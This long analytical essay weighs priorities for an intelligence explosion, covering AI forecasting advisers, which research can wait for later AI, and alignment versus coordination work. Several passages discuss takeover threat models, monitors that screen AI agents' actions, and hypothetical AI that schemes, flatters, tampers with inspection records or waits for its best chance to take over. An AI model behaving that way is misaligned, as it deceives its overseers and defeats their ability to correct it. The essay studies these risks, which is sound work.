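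Adoption may also come in jumps. Hong and colleagues dropped basic chart-making from their test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. For the other tasks, a person still has to find and fix the mistakes. Governments could adopt strategic advice from AI in the same way, slowly while officials have to check everything and quickly once they no longer do. Alexander expects people who work on AI safety to be much easier to convince than politicians. If so, better forecasts will probably improve grants and research plans before they improve treaties.

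Late adoption is dangerous in a fast explosion because officials who have never worked with an AI adviser might ignore it in a crisis, or follow it blindly because they have no time to think. They could prepare by asking AI systems a few routine questions each week, such as whether a bill will pass, and comparing the results with their staff's forecasts. After a year they would know where the AI tends to go wrong.

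That record would be less useful if models changed quickly. A developer that released a new model every three months would have replaced a model four times before anyone could score its one-year forecasts. Even ForecastBench takes 50 days to rank a new entry on its main leaderboard, and if progress were ten times faster than today, those 50 days would bring more than 16 months of progress at today's pace. Officials could rely on a model's own record in a slow explosion, but in a fast one they would have to trust the organisation and the testing methods behind it.

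### Who gets the advice first

The first people with a better forecaster can profit from predicting events more accurately than everyone else. Preseen's founder told Alexander that its AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. He didn't expect to repeat this, because the AI had already taken most of the easy money and others were starting to compete with similar systems.

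Competition may not remove a political advantage as easily as a trading advantage. A trader who falls behind this month can buy a better system next month, but a party that wins an election because it had better advice could change the voting rules before its opponents catch up. A government could also use better forecasts to identify generals who might oppose it and dismiss them before they plan to. Its critics might have no way to act on equally good advice by the time they get it.

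The faster the explosion, the larger such an advantage can get. General-purpose models now trail specialised forecasting systems by about six months, according to Alexander. If progress were ten times faster and the public still had to wait six months for access, AI insiders would have advice five years ahead of the public's, measured at today's pace of progress. The companies that develop the strongest models would get this advice first and could use it to plan their dealings with regulators.

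Wider access would reduce this danger, though it would also help people who want to do harm. Developers could give legislatures, courts and opposition parties access to an AI adviser at the same time as the executive. They could also publish forecasts on matters of public concern, which are easy to share once made. A regulator should be especially careful about using a company's AI to decide how to regulate that company. It could ask several companies' models the same question, but if those models were trained on similar data, their agreement would be weak evidence that they were right.

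## Which work can be left to later AI systems

If AI becomes good at strategic research, it will soon do far more than people do now. A question that takes someone a year to study today might take an AI an afternoon, and a funder could pay for a hundred separate studies. Some of today's research would then have been a poor use of the researcher's time, even if its conclusions were right.

### The case for waiting

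Lizka, a researcher at Forethought, argues in the February 2026 post *Which questions can't we punt?* that AI and growing human attention will eventually give the world about a hundred times its current capacity for strategic research. One more study done before then will add very little to the total, but it still matters if it informs a decision that people have to make earlier, or if it makes the later research faster or better.

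A researcher might have to choose between studying how countries should divide up distant galaxies and studying whether AI companies should have to tell governments when AI takes over most of their research. The galaxies may be worth far more in the end, but people will probably have superintelligent advisers long before anyone can reach them. Governments may need the reporting rule within two years, so on Lizka's view the researcher should work on the rule.

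Lizka puts the end of the early period a month or two after strategic research capacity reaches a hundred times today's level, because the new capacity needs time to produce results. Lizka roughly guesses that this will take five years, with a range of about 1.5 to 15.

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in 2025 that once AI does as much research as people, the amount it does will grow at least 25-fold a year. They based this on two yearly trends: the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold, and the computing power available to run models grows about 2.5-fold. At that rate, AI would go from matching human researchers to doing a hundred times as much research in about 17 months. But the estimate covers only how much research AI could do, and AI's record on strategic judgement is still weak. Whoever owns the chips would also have to choose to use them for work on strategy.

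Lizka recommends deferring work on questions about the later stages of an intelligence explosion unless there is a specific reason to do it now. One reason might be that a problem could arrive earlier than people expect, so its timing is worth studying now even if the problem itself can wait. Another is that AI may learn to do research with existing concepts before it can invent better ones. If so, working out now what counts as a single AI agent when thousands of copies share a memory could improve a great deal of later automated work.

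Doing a little of the work early can also show people how to delegate it. One commenter on the post compared this to hiring, which is easier when the employer knows how to do the job well. Someone who has written a few good analyses of space law will be better at judging an AI's analysis, and can use their own as training examples. Lizka also recommends a low-effort first attempt at most postponed questions, in case postponing them is a mistake.

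### Aligning early systems and aligning superintelligence

Lizka applies the same presumption to alignment. Much of the work on aligning superintelligence can wait, particularly work on scenarios where it arrives in a world much like today's, or on agents whose intelligence grows without limit. But work on making early AI systems safe enough to trust with important tasks, including research on how to align their successors, is needed now.

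People can't rely on the first automated researchers to make themselves trustworthy. If those systems are scheming, or just produce convincing nonsense, all the work people planned to leave to them is at risk. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of answering a strategic question well and in time if the early systems are trustworthy, and a 10% chance if they aren't. Raising the chance that they are trustworthy from 50% to 60% then raises the chance of a good answer from 45% to 52%. The same gain applies to every other question that people plan to leave to AI, whereas a year spent on the theory of superintelligence helps with only one.

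Some work on early systems is not urgent, because AI agents can already reduce known failures with few resources. Tests that catch misleading research are more urgent, because people need them before they can rely on the agents. Some theoretical work on superintelligence also cannot wait, because it may take years of thinking in which each idea depends on the one before. Lizka accepts that working directly on very powerful systems now is reasonable on some views of AI. For example, people who think that any AI able to help enough could already take over would not expect to get safe help by waiting.

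Whether the work can wait also depends on the explosion's speed. If AI progresses ten times faster than today, it will advance as much as it would in 20 months at today's pace during the two months that new research capacity needs to produce results. A hundredfold increase in alignment research might then come too late for the first superintelligence. In a slower explosion, people could use the new capacity for a year or more before they needed the answers.

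### How large the discount is

In a comment on the post, Ord agreed that timing matters but objected that nobody can be sure the later work will happen. The explosion might take place inside a company that does no research on the question. AI might improve more slowly at the kind of thinking the question requires. Or people might need the answer sooner than they expected.

To estimate how much this matters, let *p* now stand for the chance that AI does a hundred times as much work on a question as people could, before anyone needs the answer. Otherwise, suppose AI adds nothing. Ord assumes logarithmic returns for dividing effort between questions, which means that each doubling of the total work on a question does the same amount of good. One more unit of work is then worth less in proportion to how much work there is in total. If AI does a hundred times as much, a unit of work today is worth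 about a hundredth of what it would otherwise be. Its expected value is therefore multiplied by about

(1 − *p*) + *p*/100.

The table shows this multiplier and how much better a late question must be, before the discount, to match a question that AI will not help with.

| Chance of AI help in time (*p*) | Multiplier on work done now | How much better the late question has to be |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.505 | 2.0 times |
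| 80% | 0.208 | 4.8 times |
| 90% | 0.109 | 9.2 times |
| 99% | 0.020 | 50 times |

Ord points out that the value of a person's work varies enormously between topics, so their best late topic will fairly often be more than twice as good as their best early one. A lawyer with ten years' experience of space treaties might do three times as much good on space governance as on anything more urgent, if AI help never came. At *p* = 50%, space governance is still about 1.5 times as good, so the lawyer should stay. The lawyer should switch at 90%, where it is about a third as good. The option to postpone late work therefore lowers the value of doing it now, and Ord objects to treating that option as grounds for ruling it out.

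Under the same assumptions, a funder can work out how to divide researchers between questions. If a question has importance *I* and people have already put *W* units of work into it, another unit is worth about *I*(1 − *p*)/*W*, ignoring the small *p*/100 term. The best division makes this value equal for every question, so the work on each should be proportional to *I*(1 − *p*). With 160 researchers and three equally important questions whose chances of AI help are zero, 50% and 90%, the funder should assign 100, 50 and 10. If the last question is four times as important as the others, it should get 40 researchers for every 100 on the first. Ord concludes that late questions should get more than the minimal effort Lizka suggests.

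Ord warns that the choice between overwhelming help and none may be distorting the result, but a more gradual case gives a similar answer. Suppose there is a 25% chance of no help, a 50% chance that AI does ten times as much work as people, and a 25% chance that it does a hundred times as much. The multiplier is 0.25 + 0.05 + 0.0025, or about 0.30. Even tenfold help removes most of the value of working now, and 0.25 of the remaining 0.30 comes from the chance that help doesn't arrive. For choosing what to work on, whether AI help arrives in time matters much more than whether it is tenfold or a hundredfold.

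### Planning for the worlds without AI help

Forethought's Owen Cotton-Barratt accepted Ord's arithmetic but doubted that a discount was the best way to think about the problem. He thought that if early work on a late question matters mainly when AI help doesn't come, the people doing it should plan for that situation. For example, a team writing a guide to space law couldn't assume that ministers would have an AI to explain it. The guide would have to be short, and the team might do better to train a few diplomats who could use it. Ord agreed, and thought it was easier to plan this way within a project than when choosing between projects.

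The discount also depends on how much good a given amount of work does in worlds without timely AI help. At *p* = 90%, doubling the work's value in those worlds raises the multiplier from 0.109 to 0.209, and halving it lowers the multiplier to 0.059. Cotton-Barratt is unsure which is more realistic. He expects those worlds to go significantly worse, which could mean that a good piece of research would fix more, or that the situation would be too bad for research to make much difference.

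A third possibility, which both of them think could be important, is to make AI help more likely. Suppose the future is worth 70 points with timely AI help on a major question and 50 without it. Raising *p*, the chance of that help, by one percentage point then adds 0.2 points of expected value. If *p* is 90%, human research on the question would have to improve the outcome without AI help by two points to do as much good, because that outcome has only a 10% chance of happening. If *p* is 50%, an improvement of 0.4 points would be enough. So the more likely AI help already is, the more human research has to achieve to match another percentage point of *p*. This doesn't settle which is easier, since the last few percentage points of *p* may also be the hardest to gain.

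Work of this kind might include negotiating access to strong models for researchers outside AI companies, or building tests of strategic judgement. People can also improve the advice that later AI systems will give them. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a superintelligent adviser could flatter a politician and help with any selfish plan, or could challenge the politician's views and refuse to help with harmful plans. Developers already write specifications for how their models should behave, and the standards they set now might carry over to much more capable advisers. If people wait until superintelligence arrives to set these standards, they may have to rely on an adviser that flatters them for guidance on how to improve it.

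### Can anyone be more than 90% sure of help?

Ord finds it hard to give more than a 90% chance that AI will do a very large amount of work on an important question in time, except in a few cases. Researchers outside AI companies might lack access to the best tools. They might also need the analysis years before the decision, because people take time to accept new ideas. And AI might get much better at engineering before it does at philosophy.

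Cotton-Barratt thinks that confidence above 90% is often reasonable. He doesn't assume that people will do something useful as soon as they can, but an intelligence explosion would bring enormous progress of many kinds, and some things people eventually want to do will be far harder than others. By the time they can do the hardest, good strategic research may have been easy to get for years. He compares this to someone before the Industrial Revolution predicting that people would have much more capacity to think about space strategy before anyone reached the moon.

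The comparison works because the industrial growth that made moon landings possible also paid for universities, computers and many more scientists. Dividing up the galaxies is similar because building the spacecraft would probably take a huge amount of AI labour, some of which could go to studying the law. Aligning superintelligence is different because companies could build a superintelligence, within months if the explosion is fast, using AI that is excellent at AI research but poor at judging safety. A value of *p* above 90% therefore seems reasonable for the galaxies but hard to defend for superintelligence.

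Timely help requires capable AI, access to it, and enough time to use the results. If these three conditions are independent, each has to be about 97% likely for the chance of all three to exceed 90%. The required probability could be lower than 97% because a slow and open explosion would make all three more likely together, but each would still have to be more than 90% likely.

Ord also told Robert Wiblin in a podcast interview that a lot depends on whether AI progress needs rare creative ideas or mostly a long series of small improvements. He thought current models might manage the small improvements but had yet to show that they could produce an idea like connectionism, the approach behind neural networks. AI's solutions to open problems in 2026 are evidence against this doubt in mathematics. They are weaker evidence about strategy, because nobody can check a new way of thinking about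 AI risk the way mathematicians can check a proof.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord disagree partly because they start from different expectations. Cotton-Barratt treats timely help as the default because tools for strategic research are an obvious thing to build and many people will want them. Ord gives more weight to the ways things could turn out differently. Cotton-Barratt would stake a substantial part of the total effort on his view, but not all of it. The difference still matters in practice, because someone who puts *p* at 85% should give a question three times as much work as someone who puts it at 95%.

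If *p* is 70% for aligning superintelligence, the multiplier is about 0.31. That is a large discount, but if the problem is four times as important as an urgent question that AI can't help with, it should still get about 1.2 times as much work as that question. The argument for postponing is therefore a reason to shift alignment research towards early systems, but work on superintelligence can still be reasonable.

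### Problems that can't wait for superintelligence

Lizka's argument is about research, which is mostly thinking. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* covers a wider range of preparation and identifies problems that people can't leave to an aligned superintelligence, even if they are certain to get one.

Some problems arrive before the AI that could help solve them. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that a group of people could use AI of intermediate ability to take complete control of a country or an AI company. They expect this danger to come before AI takeover, because it is easier for AI to seize control on behalf of people who already have a lot of power. Suppose that AI can run the surveillance and drones a president would need to stay in office illegally ten months into an explosion, but AI able to help courts and legislators design better safeguards arrives in month 16. If the president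 acts in month 12, the president will control the later, better AI, and nobody else can use it to restore the balance of power. Legal limits on how the government uses AI would therefore have to be in force by month ten.

Lizka likewise thinks it may be important to guard against coups that are possible with near-term AI. For coups that would require much stronger AI, Lizka sees little reason to design detailed defences yet, although it may be worth building a coalition of people who will oppose such coups.

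Sometimes people can postpone the problem itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an international agreement not to send probes to settle space beyond the Solar System, at least for now or without wide approval. People could then use superintelligence to work out how to govern space before anyone claimed it. But countries would have to negotiate the agreement before the first launch.

Other problems need a long lead time. Treaties and new institutions often take years, and so does human learning. MacAskill and Moorhouse liken a tenfold acceleration to a world where technology advances at its usual pace but people are awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Procedures can cause delays too. The US drug regulator must give at least 15 days' notice of its advisory meetings, which may partly explain why its meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine took place almost a month after the trial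 results came out. If AI advanced at ten times today's pace, it would make five months' worth of progress during a 15-day notice period.

Suppose a defence ministry wants 50 officials who understand AI well enough to notice when its advice is wrong, and training them takes two years of study and practice. In the earlier example of an explosion with *r* = 1.5, officials who start on the first day will finish when AI progress is nearly four times as fast as at the start, and they will have missed most of the period in which people had time to think. If they started two years earlier, they would be ready on the first day. AI tutors might shorten the course, but they couldn't give the officials two years' experience of seeing which advice turned out well. Physical defences such as masks also need an early start.

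Work that affects who holds power may be the hardest to leave to later AI systems. An American president serves for four years, so an explosion that starts at a random time has about a 38% chance of including an inauguration if it lasts 18 months, and about a 13% chance if it lasts six. The president at the start will usually still be in office at the end. If AI research becomes fully automated at the end of 2028, Kokotajlo's median estimate, American voters will have chosen the next president only weeks earlier. People who want a more responsible leader during the explosion would have to act before the election, because later AI systems could not rerun it. Company boards can replace a chief executive at any time, but finding a successor can take months.

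People may also stop wanting to share power once they know who is likely to have it. Suppose five groups can each accept a guaranteed 20% of the power or compete for all of it, and each values a share of power at its square root. The guaranteed share is worth about 0.45 to each group, while an equal chance of winning everything is worth only 0.2, so all five should sign while their chances are equal. But a group that comes to think its chance of winning is above 45% would rather compete, and the agreement fails even though the other four still want it. MacAskill and Moorhouse make the same point about rules within a country. Nearly every American might agree today that no small group should be able to take over the government, but those who later expect to gain from a takeover will have reason to resist such rules.

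Rules can also shape what happens long after people write them, which complicates the case for leaving space governance to AI. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on the use of outer space by around 2027, and the last significant one has lasted for nearly 60 years almost unchanged. The decision about how to divide up the galaxies can wait, but a clause that diplomats accept next year could still limit the options.

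### Six kinds of work

| Work | Can it wait? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Making the first AI researchers trustworthy | No | People have to trust these systems before they can leave other work to them. |
| Theory for aligning AI far beyond human ability | Partly | Trustworthy earlier systems could do most of it, but they may not arrive in time. |
| Laws against using AI to seize power | No | A group could seize power before better AI arrives, and would then control that AI. |
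| Training officials to judge AI advice | No | Experience takes years to gain, however fast AI improves. |
| Rules for dividing up distant galaxies | Mostly | AI help will almost certainly come first, but treaties signed soon could set lasting precedents. |
| Searching for drug candidates by hand | Mostly | AI will soon do far more of the same work, so the search helps mainly patients who need a drug before then. |

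## Whether the priority on alignment survives

Making the first automated researchers trustworthy and passing laws against using AI to seize power are both urgent, so someone who could work on either has to choose. The usual reason for choosing alignment is that failure there would ruin everything else, since laws won't restrain an AI that has already taken over. But the choice also depends on how likely each failure is and how much another year of work on each problem would help.

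### Two chances multiplied together

Let *a* now be the chance that people avoid AI takeover, and *g* the chance that everything else goes well if they do. "Everything else" includes preventing coups and wars and making good decisions about the long-term future. Success requires both, so its chance is *a* × *g*.

If a programme of alignment work raises *a* by Δ*a*, it raises the chance of success by *g* × Δ*a*. Coordination, defence and better advice can raise *g*. Some of this work also raises *a*, for example an agreement that gives safety researchers more time. Leaving out a very small term, alignment is the better choice only if

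*g* × Δ*a* (from alignment) > *a* × Δ*g* + *g* × Δ*a* (both from the other work).

Success is impossible if either *a* or *g* is zero. For example, *g* would be zero if a dictator were certain to use aligned AI to rule forever. We can't tell from this where another year of work would do more.

This argument came up in a forum discussion of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. A critic who put the chance of AI takeover at about 90% thought it outweighed every other challenge in the paper. A co-author replied that even if one failure would undermine everything, it doesn't follow that all work should go into preventing it. A car crash on the way to the ceremony would ruin a wedding, but nobody spends the whole wedding budget on car safety. The critic objected that crashes are rare, and compared the situation instead to a wedding where one partner is about to join a Mars mission that half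 the engineers on the guest list expect to be fatal. In that case, the critic argued, it would make sense to spend the whole budget on stopping the mission.

The author also compared two people, one who gives AI takeover a 60% chance and one who gives it 1%. If a given effort removes the same fraction of the risk for both, the first person should value work against takeover 60 times as much as the second does. The first person should value other work about 0.4 times as much as the second does, because *a* is 40% instead of 99%. At the critic's 90% chance of takeover, other work would keep about a tenth of its value. So a pessimist should favour work against takeover mainly because there is more risk to remove, and only if the work can remove it.

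The critic doubted that alignment research could succeed in time, because nobody has shown that people can align a superintelligence even in principle, and the critic expected one within five to ten years. If alignment can't be solved by then, alignment research has a Δ*a* close to zero and loses the comparison as well. The critic wanted a global moratorium instead, and the author accepted that the paper should perhaps have emphasized pausing more.

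### An example with two paths

Suppose a funder can pay for one large programme, in either alignment or coordination, and considers only two paths. On the silent path, the explosion starts in a world much like today's. On the epistemics-first path, AI has already improved how people forecast and negotiate. All the numbers are illustrative.

| | Silent path | Epistemics first |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of avoiding takeover (*a*) | 0.6 | 0.8 |
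| Chance that the rest goes well (*g*) | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Effect of the alignment programme | adds 0.02 to *a* | adds 0.005 to *a* |
| Effect of the coordination programme | adds 0.005 to *g* | adds 0.01 to both |
| Gain in success from alignment | 0.0120 | 0.0025 |
| Gain in success from coordination | 0.0030 | 0.0131 |

Alignment does four times as much good as coordination on the silent path, and coordination does about five times as much as alignment on the other. If the silent path has probability *q*, alignment wins when

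0.0120*q* + 0.0025(1 − *q*) > 0.0030*q* + 0.0131(1 − *q*).

This requires *q* to be above about 54%. Someone who gives the silent path only a 50% chance could therefore agree that alignment comes first on that path and still choose coordination.

If alignment work achieves half as much on both paths, the threshold rises to about 80%. If instead coordination achieves half as much on the epistemics-first path, perhaps because officials are slow to adopt the new tools, the threshold falls to about 31%. Reasonable people could easily disagree by this much about either assumption, so someone who is 60% confident in the silent path can't conclude much from that confidence alone.

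At the 54% threshold, a funder who knew which path was coming before choosing a programme would do about 1.6 times as much good as one who had to guess. Forethought thinks that knowing which effects of AI will come first would guide decisions at least as much as knowing when AI will arrive, and that people have neglected the question. But a funder who waits to find out loses time, and on the silent path there may be no clear sign until the explosion has begun.

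### How much alignment work companies do themselves

An extra alignment programme may add less on the epistemics-first path if AI companies do more of the work themselves. Shlegeris (2022), in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work*, argues that this depends on how gradually AI becomes powerful. In a fast takeoff, the danger never looks much more obvious than it does now, so people who already worry about existential risk do most of the alignment research. In a slow takeoff, many of the same problems appear first in weaker systems, and industry works on them. People worried about existential risk should then work on the parts of the problem they expect industry to miss.

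For example, researchers have proposed having AIs debate each other to help people evaluate their answers. Shlegeris came to think that developers would obviously use simple versions of such methods without anyone urging them to, but he was less sure they would push the methods to their limits. Choosing a research project in a slow takeoff therefore depends partly on predicting which dangers will be obvious to whom, and when.

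AI companies do a lot of alignment work in 2026, as Shlegeris expected. Anthropic has used its models to find fixes for known alignment failures, and it also uses AI to monitor AI. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from a Chinese technology site, describes two monitoring systems. One checks AI agents' actions before they happen, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. The other reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 go to a person.

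Safety research gets a small share of developers' resources. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's research and development compute in one week of that month. In the earlier illustration of the safety tax, where each unit of capability work calls for 0.1 units of safety work, a 6% share is enough only if AI speeds up safety research at least 1.6 times as much as capability research. Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs less compute than training a leading model, so the share doesn't measure total effort. But safety's share of staff is small too. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* put safety teams at under 5% of staff at each of five large developers, and under 1% at one.

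Companies also have reasons to withhold some of the information outsiders need. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually deep access to the company. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, but readers can't check much of the reasoning behind them. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, Mills (2026) reports that industry insiders said the race for AI supremacy may be impossible to reconcile with safety.

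Shlegeris was right about the kind of work companies would take on, but there is little evidence that they do enough of it. Outsiders can still add a lot by working on problems that companies have little reason to solve, such as independent tests for hidden aims. If choosing such problems doubles the alignment programme's gain on the epistemics-first path, from 0.005 to 0.01, the threshold falls from 54% to about 47%.

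Alignment research can also backfire. *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* argues that alignment researchers played a major role in advancing AI capabilities over the last decade, and helped the three leading companies push towards human-level AI in the name of safety. Suppose a programme adds 0.02 to *a* by making AI safer but subtracts 0.01 by bringing the explosion forward, which halves its benefit. If the same happens on both paths, the threshold returns to 80%. This objection applies more to better training methods than to tests for hidden aims, because a developer can use the training methods directly to build a more capable product.

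### Other safety work needs AI that people can trust

Alignment can raise *g* as well as *a*. AI can help people negotiate treaties, repair software and compare plans, but only if they can rely on it. An AI inspector that tampers with its records could wreck a treaty, and an AI adviser with its own aims could steer a government towards a plan that gives the AI more control. Alignment therefore looks like a prerequisite for much of the work that competes with it for priority.

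Suppose the alignment programme in the example also adds 0.005 to *g* on the epistemics-first path, because governments can use AI advice with fewer mistakes. Its gain on that path rises from 0.0025 to 0.0065, and the threshold falls from 54% to about 42%. Coordination still does twice as much good on that path, but a funder can now prioritise alignment without thinking the silent path more likely than not.

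How far this argument applies depends on what people need to trust the AI to do. They can test a software fix before installing it and score a forecaster on thousands of past questions without knowing its aims. They need much more assurance before letting an AI inspect a rival's data centre or design its own successor. The argument therefore supports work on the early systems that people will use for such jobs. It gives much less support to theories about AI far beyond human ability, because treaty negotiators will not be using such AI next year.

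Some of the alternatives hardly need AI. Masks filter viruses and courts can enforce limits on presidents whether or not anyone has solved alignment. Alignment also depends on other work. Researchers need time, which an agreement could provide, and secure data centres, because a thief won't finish testing a stolen model before using it.

A prerequisite also isn't always the best thing to improve. If officials ignore most of the good advice AI gives them, work on adoption will do more than work on the AI. Improving the AI will do more if officials follow its advice eagerly and that advice is often wrong. At present, AI is neither reliable enough for the most sensitive jobs nor widely used in government, so the prerequisite argument strengthens the case for alignment without making the other work pointless.

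### What the date of the explosion changes

Forethought's research note on leverage, by Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill, uses the same product to compare explosions that begin in 2027, 2035 or 2045. The note separates "takeover impact", the reduction in takeover risk multiplied by the value of the future without takeover, from "trajectory impact", the improvement in that future multiplied by the chance of avoiding takeover. In the notation here, these are *g* × Δ*a* and *a* × Δ*g*, where *g* now measures how good the future is compared with the best achievable one.

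To estimate *g*, each author multiplied four probabilities. Each assumes that people have avoided AI takeover and the failures in the rows above it.

| Chance of | Taylor: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding control by fewer than 20 people | 76% / 80% / 75% | 80.1% / 86.5% / 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% / 96% / 95% | 98.5% / 97% / 95.5% |
| Enough people in power having good enough values | 57% / 65% / 55% | 16% / 19.5% / 13.7% |
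| Avoiding later failures of reflection or bargaining | 50% / 55% / 40% | 34.5% / 41.6% / 40.1% |
| Product | 0.21 / 0.27 / 0.16 | 0.044 / 0.068 / 0.042 |

The note gives Taylor's result for 2045 as 0.14, but the four factors multiply to about 0.16. With the corrected figure, Taylor's 2035 future is about 75% better than the 2045 one, instead of 93%. Both authors still rate 2035 highest.

The 2027 future scores lower mainly because a rapid explosion makes it easier for a tiny group to seize power. Taylor estimates that, if the United States gains a decisive lead, the risk of a coup there is roughly 22% in 2027, 10% in 2035 and 7% in 2045. The 2045 future scores lower because both authors think that China is more likely to lead then, and that extreme concentration of power is more likely if China leads. One commenter objected that the note hardly explains why the United States would lose its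 lead. The note does suggest that China may learn to make advanced chips itself, and that a later explosion may depend more on producing chips in bulk, which could favour China.

Forethought draws on these estimates to suggest that experienced researchers who can start immediately may do better to focus on an early explosion, while funders should aim closer to 2035. Work on improving futures in which no takeover occurs is better aimed at an even later explosion, because takeover is then more likely to be avoided.

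The case for funding later rests partly on the expected growth of funders' resources. The effective altruism movement, which funds much of this work, has historically grown by 10–25% a year. At that rate, its resources would be two to six times as large after eight years. But Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, points out that much of the money comes from people whose wealth depends on AI companies. One person Chen consulted got an estimate from Claude of a 10% chance that the companies' value or revenue would crash by 80% within two years, and this person thought the real chance was, if anything, higher. A crash is more likely if AI progress slows, and a slowdown would also delay the explosion. Funders who save for 2035 could therefore have the least money if the explosion does come late, unless they sell some of their AI shares first.

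Preparing for an early explosion may also be the safer choice for researchers who are unsure of the date. A commenter on *Broad Timelines* expects work aimed at short timelines to remain fairly useful if AI takes longer, and work aimed at long timelines to be less useful if AI arrives early. A plan for reducing risk with today's methods can be improved later, while a ten-year career plan doesn't help if AI arrives in 2027.

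Taylor and MacAskill say they could easily have ranked 2027 first if they had made the estimates on another day. The note is also more informative about dates than about the shape of an intelligence explosion.

Taylor and MacAskill largely agree about dates, but their estimates imply very different priorities between alignment and other work. If *a* is 0.6 in 2027, raising *g* by one percentage point is worth about three times as much as raising *a* by one point on Taylor's estimate of *g*, and about 14 times as much on MacAskill's. Most of this difference comes from how likely each thinks it is that people in power will have good enough values, which is a question about ethics as much as about AI.

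### Alignment first on every path

People who put alignment first on every path can argue, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, that even a slow takeoff includes a dangerous step from AI weak enough to study safely to AI strong enough that a mistake can't be undone.

One defender of this view imagines 24 things changing at that step. In this scenario, researchers have seen early signs of 12 changes and anticipated another six, but the last six surprise them. A third of the safety methods that had worked before then fail, and people lose control. Spreading the changes over several years gives researchers more time to prepare, but they could still miss the six that matter.

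A critic replied that two thirds of the methods might be plenty. If six independent monitors each fail a third of the time, all six fail together only about once in 730 cases. The defender would need to show that the methods are likely to fail together, which could happen if they all rely on the same mistaken assumption. If AI improves gradually, the changes are also more likely to come one at a time, so people could repair one method before they needed the next.

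The priority on alignment also depends on whether AI develops the goal of taking over at about the same time as the ability. If the goal appears much earlier, researchers can study it in weak systems and test ways to remove it. If it appears much later, they can get help from highly capable AI that isn't working against them. People face AI that is both able and motivated to take over with little experience and no trustworthy help only if the two appear close together. A fast explosion makes this more likely because it shortens every stage. One researcher on the more optimistic side of this debate thought three years with AI near human level would make takeover about a third as likely.

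Alignment comes first on every path only if it also comes first on the epistemics-first path. In the example, the programme would have to add more than 0.026 to *a* on that path, over five times the assumed gain. This could happen if companies neglected a problem that outsiders knew how to solve. It is harder to believe that alignment comes first on every path for the field as a whole than for an individual. For example, a specialist in neural networks who knows nothing about treaties may do more good in alignment on every path.

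### A mixed portfolio

The case for spreading effort beyond alignment starts with the possibility that a future without catastrophe could still be far worse than the best achievable one. Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025) gives humanity an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophes such as extinction and AI takeover, but puts the value of the resulting future at only 10% of the best achievable. On these figures, eliminating the risk of catastrophe would gain 2% of the best achievable value, while making the future as good as possible would gain 72%. Raising the future's quality from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk.

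These figures estimate how much there is to gain without accounting for how much anyone can achieve. In *Supplement: The Basic Case for Better Futures*, MacAskill (2026) guesses that work on the quality of the future is 10 to 100 times as neglected, but says that if the case for it fails, the reason is probably that the work can't succeed. A company can fund alignment research by itself, but it can't write the rules for space or grant rights to AIs. Building a new field can take years, so this work looks better if human-level AI is at least three years away.

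Saving a badly run world may also be worth less than it seems. MacAskill imagines two equally likely worlds. In the well-run world, the risk of catastrophe is 2% and the future would be 19% as good as possible. In the badly run one, the risk is 38% and the future would be 1% as good as possible. If an intervention prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that it did so in the badly run world. The expected value of the future it saves is therefore 1.9% of the best possible, compared with an average of 10% across the two worlds. This is a reason to pair work on preventing takeover with work on institutions, since better institutions would make the rescued future more valuable.

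Diminishing returns are a more robust reason to spread effort, because they don't depend on such a low estimate of the future's quality. Suppose the gains in the earlier example apply when alignment and coordination have equal numbers of people, and that each doubling of a field does the same amount of good. A funder who is 70% confident in the silent path should then put about 60% of people into alignment and 40% into coordination. At 90% confidence, alignment's share rises only to about 73%. If either field already has more than its share, the next person should join the other.

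*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests other projects for the portfolio. For example, governments could spread data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and remove bureaucratic obstacles that would stop people from using superintelligence on other problems. Each project still needs its own good argument, because a funder who gives a little money to everything, including questions that later AI will answer easily, will waste much of it.

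### Restraint first

Some people think alignment research can't succeed in the time available. MIRI expects the technical problem to take several generations of researchers. If that is right, another programme of alignment work during a two-year explosion adds almost nothing to *a*, however much depends on *a*. An agreement to delay superintelligence avoids the danger for as long as the agreement lasts and gives researchers more time.

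In the example, restraint could come first even if it raised *a* by less than alignment does. If coordination on the silent path added 0.015 to *a*, compared with alignment's 0.02, as well as 0.005 to *g*, it would do slightly more good than alignment even on that path. Restraint would then come first however likely the silent path was.

Some of the worry comes from Anthropic, which builds these systems. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that the company wants the world to have the option of a pause. Anthropic calls the question of whether people could solve alignment if AI fully took over its own development "something we are least certain about". Rare misbehaviour could become more frequent as each generation builds the next. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds that its chief executive,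 Dario Amodei, has called for developers to coordinate on pacing the most advanced AI. A company that wants coordination may still race without it, so such statements are better evidence that the danger is real than that developers will show restraint.

People also disagree about how reliable alignment has to be. The critic in the forum discussion wanted superintelligence to be safe to at least 13 nines, which means no more than one failure in ten trillion actions. Another commenter replied that probably only hundreds or thousands of actions would give an AI a real opportunity to take over. With a thousand opportunities, a failure rate of one in 100,000 would keep the total risk at about 1%. This target is far easier to meet, but the calculation treats failures as random accidents. An AI that wanted to take over would wait for its best opportunity, so people would learn very little from counting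 its earlier good behaviour.

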